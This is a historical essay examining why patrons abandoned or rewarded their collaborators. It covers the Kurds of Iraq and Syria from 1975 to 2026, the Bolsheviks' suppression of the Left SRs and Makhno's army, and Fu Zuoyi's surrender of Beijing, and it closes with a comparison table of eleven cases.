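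The secrecy of the war in Laos probably explains much of this. Long Tieng had no American garrison to hold its runway and few Americans to rescue, and most of the public had never heard of Vang Pao's army. In 2021, people around the world watched the crowds at Kabul airport on television, and journalists had been warning for months about what might happen. That June, Air Force Times (2021) interviewed Hmong families who compared the Afghans' situation with their own.

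Veterans made a difference too. Few Americans had worked closely with the Hmong, whereas hundreds of thousands had served in Afghanistan, and many of them spent August 2021 trying to guide former interpreters to the airport. Individual soldiers had also helped allies elsewhere. When militia-aligned officers in Iraq imprisoned Mohammed Karaghool, who had fought beside American Special Forces, one of his former American comrades campaigned for his release. Karaghool reached the United States after waiting two and a half years for his visa.

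Publicity and veterans could put pressure on one government but could not stop the next from changing its policy. Congress created the special visa, but officials still had to issue each one, and a president could bar the holders from entering. Many Afghans who arrived in 2021 had only temporary permission to stay. A 1977 law allowed refugees from Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia to become permanent residents, but a similar bill for Afghans, introduced in 2022, stalled.

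Citizenship is much harder to take away. Permanent residents usually have to wait five years to apply for it, so most of the Afghans who left Kabul in 2021 could not have qualified before the second half of 2026. By then, the government had put citizenship applications from Afghans on hold.

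## Why were Kurdish forces abandoned so often, and what did they gain?

Kurdish forces in Iraq and Syria lost American support several times between 1975 and 2026, while the Hmong lost it once. Until recently, Kurdish leaders kept going back to the United States for help. Yet the Kurds of northern Iraq have largely governed themselves since 1991, which few other abandoned allies have managed.

The Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and have no state of their own. All four governments have fought Kurdish movements at home, and have sometimes armed Kurds in a neighbouring country to weaken its government.

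### The shah's war in Iraq

Mustafa Barzani led most of the major Kurdish revolts in Iraq from the 1940s onwards. In March 1970 he and Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, agreed on Kurdish self-government but not on whether the Kurdish region should include Kirkuk and its oilfields. The shah of Iran had funded Barzani for years and wanted him to keep fighting Iraq.

In 1970 and 1971, American officials turned down proposals to help the Kurds. One ambassador warned that if the United States started helping and then withdrew, people might misunderstand its reasons. But in April 1972 Iraq signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, and in May President Nixon visited Tehran and accepted the shah's argument that Iraq was a danger to the region. American aid to the Kurds began that July, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian.

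The best evidence of what the two patrons intended is *The Unexpurgated Pike Report* (1992), by the House Select Committee on Intelligence, which Otis Pike chaired. The House voted in 1976 to keep the report secret until the White House had censored it, but the text had already leaked. It calls Iran "our ally" and the Kurds an "ethnic group". The Los Angeles Times' *A People Betrayed* (1991) uses their names.

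The committee found that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had decided on the project in extraordinary secrecy. Senior officials who were supposed to debate such operations received a one-paragraph description to initial, after Nixon's envoy had told the shah that the United States would help. The Americans spent $16 million over three years, and Iran spent far more. In April 1974, *Backchannel Message From the Ambassador to Iran (Helms)* reported that the shah was raising his annual aid from about $30 million to about $75 million.

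Neither patron wanted the Kurds to win. The committee wrote that Nixon, Kissinger and the shah "hoped that our clients would not prevail" and preferred a level of fighting that would drain Iraq. According to a CIA memo of March 1974, neither Iran nor the United States wanted the matter "resolved one way or the other". In October 1973, while Iraq was fighting Israel, Kissinger had told the Kurds not to launch an offensive. The committee took this as further evidence of cynicism, but the order is weaker evidence than the memo, because the CIA's director had advised against the attack and may have expected it to fail.

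Barzani knew none of this. According to Korn (1994), in *The Last Years of Mustafa Barzani*, he distrusted the shah but believed the American money guaranteed that the shah would not suddenly cut him off. He told the Americans that he trusted no other major power and that, if he won, his people were ready to become the 51st state. He also sent Kissinger three rugs, and later a gold and pearl necklace when Kissinger married.

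The committee agreed that the United States had in effect acted as a guarantor. But all American aid reached the Kurds through Iran, so if the shah closed the border, the United States could do very little.

### The Algiers agreement

In March 1974 Barzani called Iraq's Kurds to arms again. By early 1975 he had about 100,000 fighters, but they had little defence against Iraq's tanks and aircraft. On 5 March the shah and Saddam announced a deal at Algiers. Iraq accepted the border Iran wanted along the Shatt al-Arab waterway, and the shah agreed to stop helping the Kurds. Iraq attacked them the next day.

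The Americans had some warning. In October 1972, two months into the project, the CIA learned that the shah was offering Iraq peace in return for giving up an earlier border treaty, but nobody seems to have told Barzani.

The shah made Barzani wait until 11 March for a meeting, then said the border would stay open for another thirty days. Barzani's aide Mahmoud Osman objected that "there was nothing said about pulling back" when Iran promised to help. The shah replied that there was nothing to discuss. A week later Barzani told his commanders he could not go on, and some of his soldiers smashed their weapons in despair.

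Barzani had already appealed to Kissinger, saying the United States had a "moral and political responsibility" towards his people. In *Backchannel Message From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft (1975) passed on Kissinger's reply, which offered admiration and prayers but no commitment. Scowcroft also told the American ambassador to raise the danger of a massacre with the Iranians, but added that working at cross purposes with Iran would be impossible.

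More than 200,000 refugees reached Iran, which later forced over 40,000 of them to return to Iraq. The committee found that the United States had refused them all asylum, although Barzani secretly flew there that August for medical treatment. A high official, often identified as Kissinger, told the committee's staff that "covert action should not be confused with missionary work".

The historian Bryan Gibson, whose book *Sold Out?* draws on declassified American papers, argues that the shah made the deal alone and against Kissinger's advice. Gibson told the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw that Kissinger was more committed to the Kurds than people had thought. Korn also reports that the deal surprised the shah's ministers and irritated Kissinger, who had wanted the Kurds to keep the Iraqi army busy.

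Gibson is probably right about who ended the war, and the committee had also written that Iran cut off the aid. But Kissinger's annoyance is poor evidence that he was loyal to the Kurds. A review of Gibson's book in the London Review of Books argues that Kissinger would have abandoned them sooner or later, since Iran, Iraq and Turkey all mattered more to him.

The committee's most damaging finding was that the Kurds might have settled with Iraq and gained some autonomy if the United States had not added its encouragement to the shah's. This is plausible, because Iraq had accepted a degree of Kurdish self-government in 1970. But the Iraqi regime had tried to assassinate Barzani at least a dozen times, so he had good reason to doubt that it would honour a settlement.

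### The uprising of 1991

On 15 February 1991, during the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a missile factory that the bloodshed could stop if the Iraqi army and people took "matters into their own hands" and forced Saddam to step aside. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's text of his remarks (1991) contains no promise to help them. But Iraqis later heard these words in a direct broadcast, according to the American radio station KCBX, and they could naturally have thought that a president with half a million soldiers nearby meant to back them up.

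Kurds in the north and Shia Muslims in the south rose up in March. The American commander had agreed at the ceasefire talks that Iraq could keep flying helicopters, and Saddam used them against the rebels. On 13 March, the White House press secretary said the government was "very concerned" about this (Fitzwater, 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater*), but American forces did not intervene, partly for fear that Iraq would break apart.

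Government troops killed tens of thousands of civilians in the north and south, according to Human Rights Watch's *Endless Torment* (1992). The Government of Canada's *Operation PROVIDE COMFORT (II)* says over a million Kurds fled into the mountains, where an estimated thousand people a day were dying by early April.

American policy then changed within days. The UN Security Council demanded on 5 April that Iraq stop the repression, and an American relief operation began on 6 April. Allied troops entered northern Iraq so that refugees could go home. The US Department of Defense's *Crisis in Iraq* records that the troops left by mid-July and that aircraft then enforced the security zone. A year later about three million people were living in territory held by Kurdish rebels, and in May 1992 they elected a parliament.

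Few people in Washington had planned this. Pictures of freezing refugees had embarrassed Bush. Turkey, a more valuable partner to Washington than the Kurds were, did not want hundreds of thousands of them on its soil, so for once it had its own reason to want them safe inside Iraq. The Shia who had fled to the southern marshes were hidden from the cameras, and Human Rights Watch found that other countries had virtually ignored them.

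The new zone was fragile. The aircraft protecting it flew from Turkey under an agreement that needed renewing. In 1996 one Kurdish party invited Saddam's army in to help it against another. The Americans did not drive the army out of the city it captured, but this time they took some of their associates with them. The US Air Force's *Operation Provide Comfort and Northern Watch* says that they moved nearly 7,000 Kurdish refugees to Guam and that the refugees later settled in the United States.

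When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Turkey refused to let American troops attack from its territory, which made Kurdish fighters much more useful to the Americans. Iraq's 2005 constitution recognised the Kurdistan Region, with its own parliament and security forces.

### Kirkuk and the referendum of 2017

The extremist group Islamic State drove the Iraqi army out of much of northern Iraq in 2014, and Kurdish forces took Kirkuk. Western governments armed the Kurds to fight Islamic State and seldom objected to the land they gained. A senior Kurdish official told the London Review of Books' reviewer that the United States was now a friend and that "betrayal is finished."

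Barzani's son Masoud, the region's president, called a referendum on independence for 25 September 2017. The United States and Britain asked him to put it off and negotiate with Baghdad. He went ahead, and about 93% of voters chose independence. On 16 October Iraqi troops and militias captured Kirkuk, where many fighters from a rival Kurdish party had withdrawn without a battle. President Trump said the United States was not taking sides. The Kurds lost most of the territory they had gained since 2014 and much of their oil income.

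It is hard to call this a broken promise, because nobody had promised to defend Kirkuk and the Kurds' partners had openly opposed the referendum beforehand. Kurdish leaders had a stronger case that they were misled, since weapons given almost without conditions can easily look like support for the recipient's wider aims. The Kurds did keep the autonomous region itself.

### The Syrian Democratic Forces

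In Syria, the Americans chose as their partner the main Kurdish militia, which Turkey considered a terrorist organisation. The militia had close ties to the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984. American aircraft began helping the militia in 2014, when Islamic State had nearly captured the Kurdish town of Kobani. In 2015 the militia joined Arab and other groups in the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), which took Islamic State's last Syrian village in March 2019. The SDF says about 11,000 of its fighters died in the war against Islamic State.

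In 2017 Jonathan Cohen, a State Department official, publicly called the American relationship with the militia "temporary, transactional and tactical" and said that the United States had promised it nothing. But American officers worked beside the SDF every day, and in August 2019 they persuaded it to dismantle fortifications near the Turkish border as part of a plan to reassure Turkey.

On 6 October Trump spoke to Turkey's president, and the White House announced that American troops would move out of the way of a Turkish operation. Turkey attacked three days later and seized a long strip of land where the SDF had just removed its defences. Nearly 200,000 people fled. The SDF then invited Syrian government and Russian troops into other border areas.

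After an outcry in Congress, several hundred American soldiers stayed further east, partly to guard oilfields, and the SDF held most of its territory for six more years.

### How the SDF ended

The SDF's position weakened considerably after December 2024, when rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew Syria's government. The United States now had a possible partner in Damascus, while the SDF controlled about a quarter of Syria. On 10 March 2025 the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed with al-Sharaa to bring its forces and civilian institutions into the Syrian state by the end of the year. The two sides then argued over whether SDF fighters could stay together and how much self-government the SDF's region would keep.

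In January 2026 government forces drove Kurdish fighters from their districts in Aleppo and then captured Raqqa and most of Deir ez-Zor, where many of the SDF's Arab members changed sides. The American envoy, Tom Barrack, said the SDF's original purpose as the main force against Islamic State had "largely expired". The United States helped arrange ceasefires but did not defend its old partner.

The first terms, on 18 January, required SDF fighters to join the state's forces as individuals. Better terms on 30 January let them form several brigades within the army. Al-Sharaa had also issued a decree that recognised Kurdish as a national language and offered citizenship to Kurds whom earlier governments had left stateless.

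On 25 August Abdi announced the SDF's "dissolution as an independent military force" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Kurdish-led SDF dissolves to integrate with Syrian army*). *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni, 2026), an account by Syria's state news agency, presents this as the end of a 17-month integration process. Al-Monitor's *Capitulation or compromise?* (2026) calls it the end of an era of Kurdish self-rule. In early September, an official quoted in Arab News' *Syrian official to Asharq Al-Awsat* (2026) said that integration was moving towards completion.

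Syria's Kurds therefore have some cultural rights and a place in the state's forces, but no longer have an army or a government of their own. *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved* (Aldroubi, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the cultural rights were not yet in the constitution, so a later president could probably cancel them as easily as al-Sharaa granted them.

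### Did the United States arm Iran's Kurds in 2026?

During the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, American officials considered using the Iranian Kurdish parties, which have bases in northern Iraq. They certainly courted the parties, but it is much less clear that they armed them. The Jerusalem Post opinion article *The strategic mistake of underestimating the Kurdish movement in Iran* says that Washington first voiced support for the parties and later discouraged them from taking an active part.

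Iran claimed that Turkey had stopped an American plan to overthrow the Iranian government with Kurdish help. A leader of PJAK, an armed Kurdish party, did not believe that the United States or Israel would give up such an important goal because Turkey objected, according to Al-Monitor's *PJAK leader mocks Iran’s claim Turkey spiked US Kurdish-backed regime change plan* (2026).

Mustafa Mauludi, deputy leader of another party, denied taking weapons from any state. He had reason to deny it, since admitting it would have put his party in greater danger. In Bianet's *İran Kürdistanı Siyasi Güçleri İttifakı Üyesi Mauludi* (2026), he says Trump promised to support Iranians who protested in January and then abandoned them.

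Despite the denials, Iran attacked several of these parties in the autumn and pressed Iraq to expel them all, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran strikes PAK in latest attack on Kurdish Iranian opposition groups*. Iran had bombed their bases before 2026, so it may not have needed a new excuse. Even so, a group can suffer some of the consequences of collaboration after receiving little more than encouragement.

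### Why the patrons stopped helping

The Kurds' patrons usually wanted much less than the Kurds did. The shah wanted a better border, and he had no further use for Barzani once Iraq conceded it. The Americans wanted Islamic State to lose its territory, so the SDF became less valuable to them with every town it captured. The Kurds wanted to govern themselves, and for that they needed protection long after their patrons had got what they wanted.

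The patrons also had a more valuable partner than the Kurds, either a neighbouring state or the central government. This was Iran in 1975, Iraq in 2017, Turkey in 2019 and, by 2026, the new government in Damascus. These partners could offer air bases, oil and control of borders, and most of them saw a strong Kurdish force as a threat. But the United States sometimes accepted a quarrel with Turkey over the SDF, especially while it needed ground troops against Islamic State.

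A clear written guarantee would have angered the same partners. Nixon kept the aid secret in 1972 partly because a leak would have infuriated the shah. The secrecy also meant that few people in Washington knew enough to object when the aid stopped. Governments honour most of their formal alliances, but the Kurds never had one with the United States. Their firmest guarantee was Iraq's 2005 constitution, which Kurdish parties helped to write after Saddam's government fell.

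### How much did the Kurds gain?

"Abandonment" fits 1975, when Iran and the United States cut off people they had encouraged to fight and then did little for the survivors. It also fits 2019 fairly well, because the SDF had taken down its defences at American request. The word fits less well for 1991, when the United States encouraged a revolt but had no alliance with the rebels, and for 2017, when it refused to support a decision it had advised against.

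A reviewer in the London Review of Books argues that the Kurds made steady progress despite these defeats, by advancing when the central government was weak and then trying to hold their gains. Iraqi Kurdistan is strong evidence for this. It has had an elected parliament since 1992, and its autonomy survived the loss of Kirkuk. The argument looks weaker in Syria, where the Kurds governed themselves for more than a decade and then lost most of what they had built.

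But Iraqi Kurdistan's autonomy began because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost, and drove so many refugees into the mountains that other countries felt they had to act. It was not a late payment for Barzani's services. Before then, during the 1980s, Iraqi Kurdish parties had again sided with Iran, this time in its war with Iraq, and Saddam's forces had destroyed much of the Kurdish countryside. Kurdish sources put the number who disappeared in that campaign at 182,000.

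### Why did Kurdish leaders accept new alliances?

Kurdish leaders knew this history well, and some had lived through it, but they often had no safer choice. In 2014 the defenders of Kobani could accept American air strikes or probably lose the town to Islamic State. They could think this was a good bargain without believing that the United States would protect them in 2019.

When Kurdish leaders had more time to choose, they often sought a patron. Mustafa Barzani offered the Americans access to Kirkuk's oilfields in return for protection, and Kurdish parties threatened several times to turn to Moscow if Washington refused them. Rivalry among Kurds also made waiting risky, because a leader who refused every unreliable patron might have seen another Kurdish party accept weapons and use them to dominate him. After 2014, American weapons in Iraq went mainly to Masoud Barzani's party, and its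 chief rival turned to Iran.

Some of them did misjudge their partners. Barzani thought a small American payment would restrain the shah. The official who said that betrayal was over pointed out that the Cold War had ended and that far more people could now see what happened in Kurdistan. Publicity had helped to save the Kurds in 1991, and it probably kept some American soldiers in Syria after 2019. But in January 2026 the Americans backed the government in Damascus even though the fighting was again widely visible.

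## Why did the Bolsheviks destroy the parties and armies that had helped them?

The Bolsheviks, the Marxist party that seized power in Russia in November 1917, had to share a country with the people who had helped them, whereas the Kurds' patrons could go home or find another partner. By the end of 1921 the Bolsheviks had broken up the peasant party that once sat in government with them and jailed many of Russia's anarchists. They had also driven into exile Nestor Makhno, an anarchist commander who had recently helped them win the civil war in the south.

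### Who helped in 1917?

The Bolsheviks were strong among workers and soldiers in the big cities, but most Russians were peasants, and more peasants supported the Socialist Revolutionaries (SRs). The SRs split during 1917, when their left wing, the Left SRs, turned against the Provisional Government that had replaced the tsar. The Left SRs wanted to give power to the soviets, the elected councils of workers, soldiers and peasants.

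When the Bolsheviks overthrew the Provisional Government, the other main socialist parties walked out of the national congress of soviets in protest. The Left SRs stayed and won about 29 of the 101 seats on the congress's executive committee, according to Siegelbaum's *Destruction of the Left*. Later that month they won most of the seats at a national congress of peasant soviets, which chose their leader Maria Spiridonova as its chair. The Russian Reader's *The October Revolution’s Other Party* argues that the Bolsheviks could hardly have won outside the largest cities without such allies.

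The Left SRs did less in the rising. Leon Trotsky, who had organised it, later taunted them for refusing to support it. He admitted, though, that some had stayed on the organising committee against their party's wishes.

Anarchists opposed all states, but many helped bring down the Provisional Government. In *The Bloody Week in Moscow*, the anarchist Atabekian recalls learning that his comrades had seized a printing office as the fighting in Moscow began. A Moscow anarchist newspaper called the Bolsheviks' seizure of power "a fatal error" but added that "we fought in the front ranks in October". The revolutionary writer Victor Serge quotes this boast, which may be exaggerated.

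### A government of two parties

The Left SRs joined the cabinet in December 1917. Siegelbaum lists their posts as agriculture, justice, and posts and telegraphs. *Bolshevik Party. The idea of creating a homogeneous socialist government*, on the Russian history site bibliotekar.ru, adds local government and state property. Left SRs also took senior jobs in the Cheka, the new political police.

Douds's *The Dictatorship of the Democracy* argues that the Left SRs had some real influence on the government. Their followers had also received much of what they wanted, because the Bolsheviks had adopted the SRs' land programme and let peasants divide up the big estates.

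In return, the Bolsheviks could claim to speak for peasants as well as workers. This was especially useful in January 1918, when Lenin dissolved the Constituent Assembly, an elected parliament in which the SRs had far more seats than the Bolsheviks. By supporting him, the Left SRs helped close a body that could have outvoted the Bolsheviks.

The coalition lasted about three months. In March the government accepted the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, which gave up a huge amount of territory in exchange for peace with Germany. The Left SR commissars resigned, but other Left SRs kept their posts in the Cheka and the army.

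### The raids of April 1918

The Bolsheviks attacked the anarchists first. Summers, the American consul general in Moscow, cabled home that a decree of 21 March had taken anarchist forces into the army "on equal footing" and that the authorities had since given anarchists about 30 large private houses. Three weeks after the decree, Soviet forces used artillery to storm anarchist houses across the city. The Anarchist Library's *April 2018* (2018), a hostile account, puts the day's toll at 26 buildings raided, dozens of people killed and 500 arrested.

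A Cheka statement, published in Izvestiia as *The Cheka and the Anarchists* (1918), said the operation was meant to disarm criminals hiding "under the flag of anarchism". Some of the houses may well have sheltered thieves. Summers thought the anarchists had provoked the raids by insulting an American Red Cross officer close to Lenin and Trotsky. But the Cheka had planned the operation with representatives from every part of the city, which suggests a larger aim. The government had moved to Moscow only in March, and it now had armed groups near its offices that did not obey it.

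Some of the arrested anarchists went on hunger strike. Their federation demanded that the government release or charge them, according to the Kate Sharpley Library's *From the Moscow Federation of Anarchist Groups* (1918).

### Grain and the murder of the German ambassador

That spring the cities ran short of food, and the government sent armed detachments into the countryside to take grain. It also set up committees of poor peasants, which gave the Bolsheviks a following of their own in the villages. The Left SRs saw both measures as an attack on their voters. In June the soviets' national executive expelled the Right SRs and the Mensheviks, a rival Marxist party, which made the Left SRs its only large opposition party.

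The Left SRs hoped to overturn the peace treaty at the next congress of soviets, which opened in Moscow on 4 July. But they had only 353 delegates, while the Bolsheviks had 773. The Insider says the Bolsheviks got this majority by manipulating how many delegates each local soviet could send.

Soldiers near the Ukrainian border had been attacking German troops in defiance of orders. Trotsky, in a speech reprinted in his *How the Revolution Armed*, asked the congress to approve shooting foreign agents who encouraged such attacks and resisted arrest. Boris Kamkov, a Left SR, shouted "Kerensky!" at him, the name of the head of the government that the Bolsheviks and Left SRs had both opposed. Trotsky replied that anyone who disliked the peace could prepare for the next congress.

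Two days later, Yakov Blumkin and Nikolai Andreyev, Left SRs who worked for the Cheka, entered the German embassy with forged papers and killed the ambassador, Count Mirbach. Their party's central committee had ordered the murder, hoping to restart the war. Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the Cheka, went to arrest Blumkin at the headquarters of a Cheka unit under Dmitry Popov, another Left SR. Popov's men took Dzerzhinsky hostage, and other Left SRs briefly occupied the telegraph office.

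Lenin could rely on few units in Moscow apart from his Latvian riflemen, who shelled Popov's headquarters on 7 July and ended the revolt within hours. The Bolsheviks had already detained about 450 Left SR delegates in the theatre where the congress was meeting. They released most of them gradually, but shot 13 Cheka men without trial and closed the party's main newspapers.

Left SRs who condemned the murder avoided prison but lost most of their influence. The interior commissar ordered local soviets to expel Left SRs whether or not they supported the party's leaders. One group that wanted to keep working with the Bolsheviks founded a separate party in September and merged it into the Bolshevik party in November.

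### Did the Left SRs try to seize power?

The Bolsheviks immediately called the events an attempted coup. The official account in Izvestiia's *Assassination of the German Ambassador* (1918) accuses the Left SRs of trying to take power by force from a congress in which they were a minority. The best evidence for this charge is the messages the Left SRs sent from the telegraph office. In one, they told officials not to obey Lenin's orders, and in others they announced that they had taken power. Cambridge University Library's *6 July* also says that the Left SRs expected the murder to lead to the Bolsheviks' removal.

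But the rebels did very little to bring that about. By some counts Popov had more than twice as many men as the Bolsheviks could muster at first, yet he kept them in their barracks. Nobody tried to arrest Lenin. Spiridonova went back to the congress, where the Bolsheviks could easily detain her. The party's proclamation called for overthrowing German imperialism, though it also accused leading Bolsheviks of obeying the Germans.

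The historian Alexander Rabinowitch concluded that the Left SRs wanted to change the government's policy and fought the Bolsheviks only in self-defence, except perhaps at the telegraph office. He is probably right. Even Izvestiia remarked that no sane person could think they would have held power for 24 hours.

Whatever the Left SRs intended, they had used their jobs in the government's police to kill the German ambassador, which risked a German invasion. Few governments would have kept such partners, so we can learn little from their fate about how the Bolsheviks would have treated an ally that honored its side of a bargain.

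### The bargain with Makhno

Makhno's army is a better test. It consisted mostly of peasants from south-eastern Ukraine, who wanted to run their own affairs through soviets that no party controlled. They fought beside the Red Army in 1919 against the Whites, the main anti-Bolshevik forces, but by early 1920 the two armies were fighting each other.

In the summer of 1920 the White general Pyotr Wrangel advanced from Crimea. The fullest account of what followed is *History of the Makhnovist Movement (1918-1921)* by Arshinov (1923), a member of Makhno's movement. In July and August, Makhno's side telegraphed Moscow and Kharkiv to propose a truce, but received no answer. Meanwhile, a Soviet official claimed to have written proof that Makhno was allied with Wrangel. Wrangel may have believed such claims, because he sent Makhno a letter offering weapons and supplies. Makhno's staff executed the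 messenger and published the letter.

Soviet forces were also losing to Poland, and in September Wrangel captured several more towns. The Bolsheviks then sent a delegation to Makhno's camp. Arshinov prints the agreement that the two sides concluded in October:

- The Soviet government would free imprisoned anarchists and stop persecuting them, unless they were fighting against it.
- Anarchists could publish and speak freely as long as they did not call for its violent overthrow, and could stand in elections to the soviets.
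- Makhno's army would take orders from the Red Army's command but keep its own internal structure.
- It would not accept deserters from the Red Army.
- Its soldiers' families would have the same rights as Red Army families.

Makhno's delegates also wanted a clause that would let the people in their area govern themselves, in federation with the Soviet state. The Bolsheviks said they had to consult Moscow about this clause and never signed it. They also delayed publishing the rest of the agreement, and Makhno's side refused to act on it until it was published. The Bolsheviks eventually printed the military terms, then the political terms a week later. Around the same time, the Soviet war commissariat admitted that Makhno had never been allied with Wrangel.

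### Eleven days after the victory

Makhno's troops took 4,000 prisoners in the first battles. In November some of them crossed the Sivash, a shallow strait beside Crimea, under heavy fire and helped to outflank Wrangel's defences. They reached Simferopol on 13 or 14 November. Arshinov says they contributed greatly to the victory, but Makhno had sent only about 5,000 men to a front where the Red Army had nearly 190,000. The Bolsheviks would probably have won without them, although a hostile army behind their lines could have made victory much harder.

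The last big port in Crimea fell on 15 November. When the news from Simferopol reached Makhno's headquarters at Huliaipole, his aide Hryhory Vasylivsky said, "This is the end of the agreement!" and predicted an attack within a week.

The Bolsheviks attacked on 26 November. At 3 a.m. they seized Makhno's delegates in Kharkiv and began arresting anarchists across Ukraine. Six hours later an official in Kharkiv assured Makhno's staff by telegraph that the disputed clause would be settled satisfactorily. By 11 a.m. Red troops had surrounded Huliaipole. In Crimea, the Red Army invited Makhno's commander, Semen Karetnyk, to a military meeting, then arrested and shot him. Of the 1,500 cavalrymen who fought their way out of the peninsula, 250 rejoined Makhno.

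The Bolsheviks accused Makhno of planning a revolt and refusing an order to move to the Caucasus. Arshinov replied that Makhno's headquarters had never received such an order, and that captured soldiers said they had been carrying leaflets against Makhno since mid-November. Arshinov's account is partisan, and *The Unknown Revolution* (Voline, 1947) adds little independent evidence about the attack because it quotes his description.

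An order by Mikhail Frunze, the Soviet commander in the south, is harder to dismiss as anarchist propaganda. In the order, dated 23 November, Frunze told Makhno's units to dissolve into the Red Army, which contradicted the agreement he had signed the month before. His first argument was that Wrangel's defeat meant "the task of the partisan army is completed", though he also complained about the insurgents' separate organisation. Makhno's staff did not see the order until weeks after the attack, when they read it in a newspaper.

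Neither side had expected the alliance to last. In October Makhno had publicly refused to recognise the Soviet government's authority, and his followers were using the truce to win people over. Voline was lecturing in Kharkiv, where he had to turn hundreds away each night. But the terms of the alliance allowed this campaigning, and there is no good evidence that the movement was about to attack.

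Makhno escaped from Huliaipole with a small group of horsemen. He fought on until August 1921, when he fled to Romania, and he later settled in Paris, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Nestor Makhno Archive*. Popov, the former Cheka commander from Moscow, was one of the delegates who had signed the agreement for Makhno. The Bolsheviks caught Popov in Kharkiv and shot him in 1921.

### Kronstadt and the party's own veterans

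Sailors from the Kronstadt naval base, near Petrograd, were among the Bolsheviks' most important armed supporters in 1917. In March 1921 the garrison demanded new elections to the soviets and freedom of speech for anarchists and left-wing socialists. The Red Army stormed the base across the frozen sea, and Soviet courts sentenced more than 2,000 people to death.

Within two decades the party was killing its own veterans. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a party congress in 1956 that Joseph Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the 1934 Central Committee, or about 70%. Most died in 1937 and 1938. Khrushchev had taken part in the purges and wanted to blame Stalin, but historians generally accept this figure.

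Two of the Soviet officials who had signed the agreement with Makhno, Yakov Yakovlev and Béla Kun, died in these purges. So did Jukums Vācietis, the Latvian commander who had crushed the Left SRs in 1918. The Bolsheviks had given him command of the entire Red Army soon afterwards, but his reward, like Wu Sangui's, did not last.

The veterans' deaths need a different explanation from Makhno's defeat, because by then the veterans had no independent armies or parties, and many had publicly supported Stalin. Some historians think he feared that disloyal officials would help an invader, while others stress his wish to remove anyone who might replace him. General models of purges also describe this second danger to a leader's followers.

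### Rivals for the same followers

A revolutionary party may have more to fear from its partners than a foreign conqueror does. Spain's Tlaxcalan allies could ask for lower taxes without claiming the Spanish throne. The Left SRs and Makhno, like the Bolsheviks, claimed to represent the revolution, and they appealed to many of the same people. When the Left SRs compared Trotsky to Kerensky and he reminded them that they had not supported the October rising, both sides were arguing about who had the right to rule.

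The October agreement barred Makhno from accepting Red Army deserters, which suggests that Bolshevik commanders worried, with reason, about losing soldiers to him. According to Arshinov, a week after the attack Makhno captured nearly 6,000 Red soldiers, and about 2,000 of them offered to join him. Those numbers may be too high, but an ally who can recruit the victor's soldiers is dangerous even when he keeps his promises.

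The Latvian riflemen were much less of a threat. They were indispensable in July 1918, but they could hardly claim to speak for Russia's peasants, and the Bolsheviks promoted their commander instead of disarming him.

These cases are not independent, because the same small group of leaders made most of the decisions during a civil war. Lenin's party was also unusually unwilling to share power, and other revolutionaries might have tolerated a peasant party that had resigned from government and gone into opposition.

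### The general who surrendered Beijing

China's Communists treated one former enemy far better than the Bolsheviks treated many of their allies. Fu Zuoyi commanded the Nationalist government's forces in north China, and in December 1948 the Communists put him on a list of war criminals. By January 1949 they had surrounded him and more than 200,000 of his soldiers in Beijing. He agreed to surrender the city without a battle, and his army became part of theirs.

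That autumn the new government made Fu minister of water conservancy, and he stayed in charge of water policy until 1972. He had no Communist followers who might prefer him to Mao Zedong, and he had given up his army. His treatment was also a useful example to the Nationalist generals who still held much of southern and western China. In September 1949 he helped arrange the surrender of Suiyuan, a northern province he had once governed.

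Many others who had served the Nationalists fared worse than Fu. In 1950 the government began a campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" whose targets included many former Nationalist officials and soldiers. By the government's own count, it executed about 700,000 people in the campaign.

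## What predicted whether collaborators were rewarded or discarded?

Of eleven groups of collaborators, from Rome's Italian allies to the Kurds, only two clearly held most of their reward a generation later. The Indian princes kept their thrones until 1947, and the Italians kept the Roman citizenship they had gone to war to get.

| Helpers | Promise | Delivered within a few years | A generation later | Outcome |
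|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome's Italian allies ‡ | Nothing in their treaties; a few politicians proposed citizenship | Citizenship, after many of them revolted | Citizens with an equal vote | Lastingly paid |
| Tlaxcalans † ‡ | Disputed; they later claimed freedom from tribute | Protection from the encomienda, but they paid tribute | A council of their own, which lost much of its power over the next fifty years | Paid and then eroded |
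| Veterans of Ciudad Vieja ‡ | Maya tributaries, by the veterans' account | An exemption from the encomienda, on paper | An order to pay tribute; partial relief in 1622 | Unpaid, then partly paid |
| Wu Sangui † ‡ | No known promise of permanent rule | A princely title, an army and Yunnan | An order to leave Yunnan after 29 years, then revolt and defeat | Paid, then destroyed |
| Indian princes after 1857 † | Respect for their treaties and recognition of their heirs | Both, with land and honours for some | Their families still on their thrones | Lastingly paid |
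| Britain's Native American allies ‡ | Protection of their land | Nothing in the treaty of 1783; a large grant in Canada for the Six Nations | Most of Ohio lost; the Canadian grant shrinking | Abandoned; in Canada, paid and then eroded |
| Harkis | That France would stay, and later that nobody would punish them | Discharge pay for most, passage to France for a minority | First large payments to survivors in France | Abandoned |
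| Hmong of Laos † ‡ | Support and refuge, by word of mouth | Weapons and food, then flights out for about 2,400 people | Well over 100,000 refugees in the United States; others hiding in Laos | Abandoned, though many later resettled |
| Afghan partners of the United States ‡ | A visa, by law | Visas for some and an airlift | Too early to say; new visas had almost stopped by late 2026 | Partly paid, then abandoned |
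| Kurds of Iraq and Syria ‡ | Weapons and encouragement, but no written guarantee | Aid that ended in 1975; air cover in Iraq from 1991 and in Syria from 2014 | Self-government in Iraq; no separate army or government in Syria | Abandoned several times, with lasting gains in Iraq |
| Left SRs and Makhno ‡ | Cabinet posts; freedom to organise and to keep an army | Three months in the cabinet; a truce of less than two months | No organisation left in Soviet territory | Destroyed |

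† Leaders and ordinary members fared very differently.
‡ The outcome is open to dispute.

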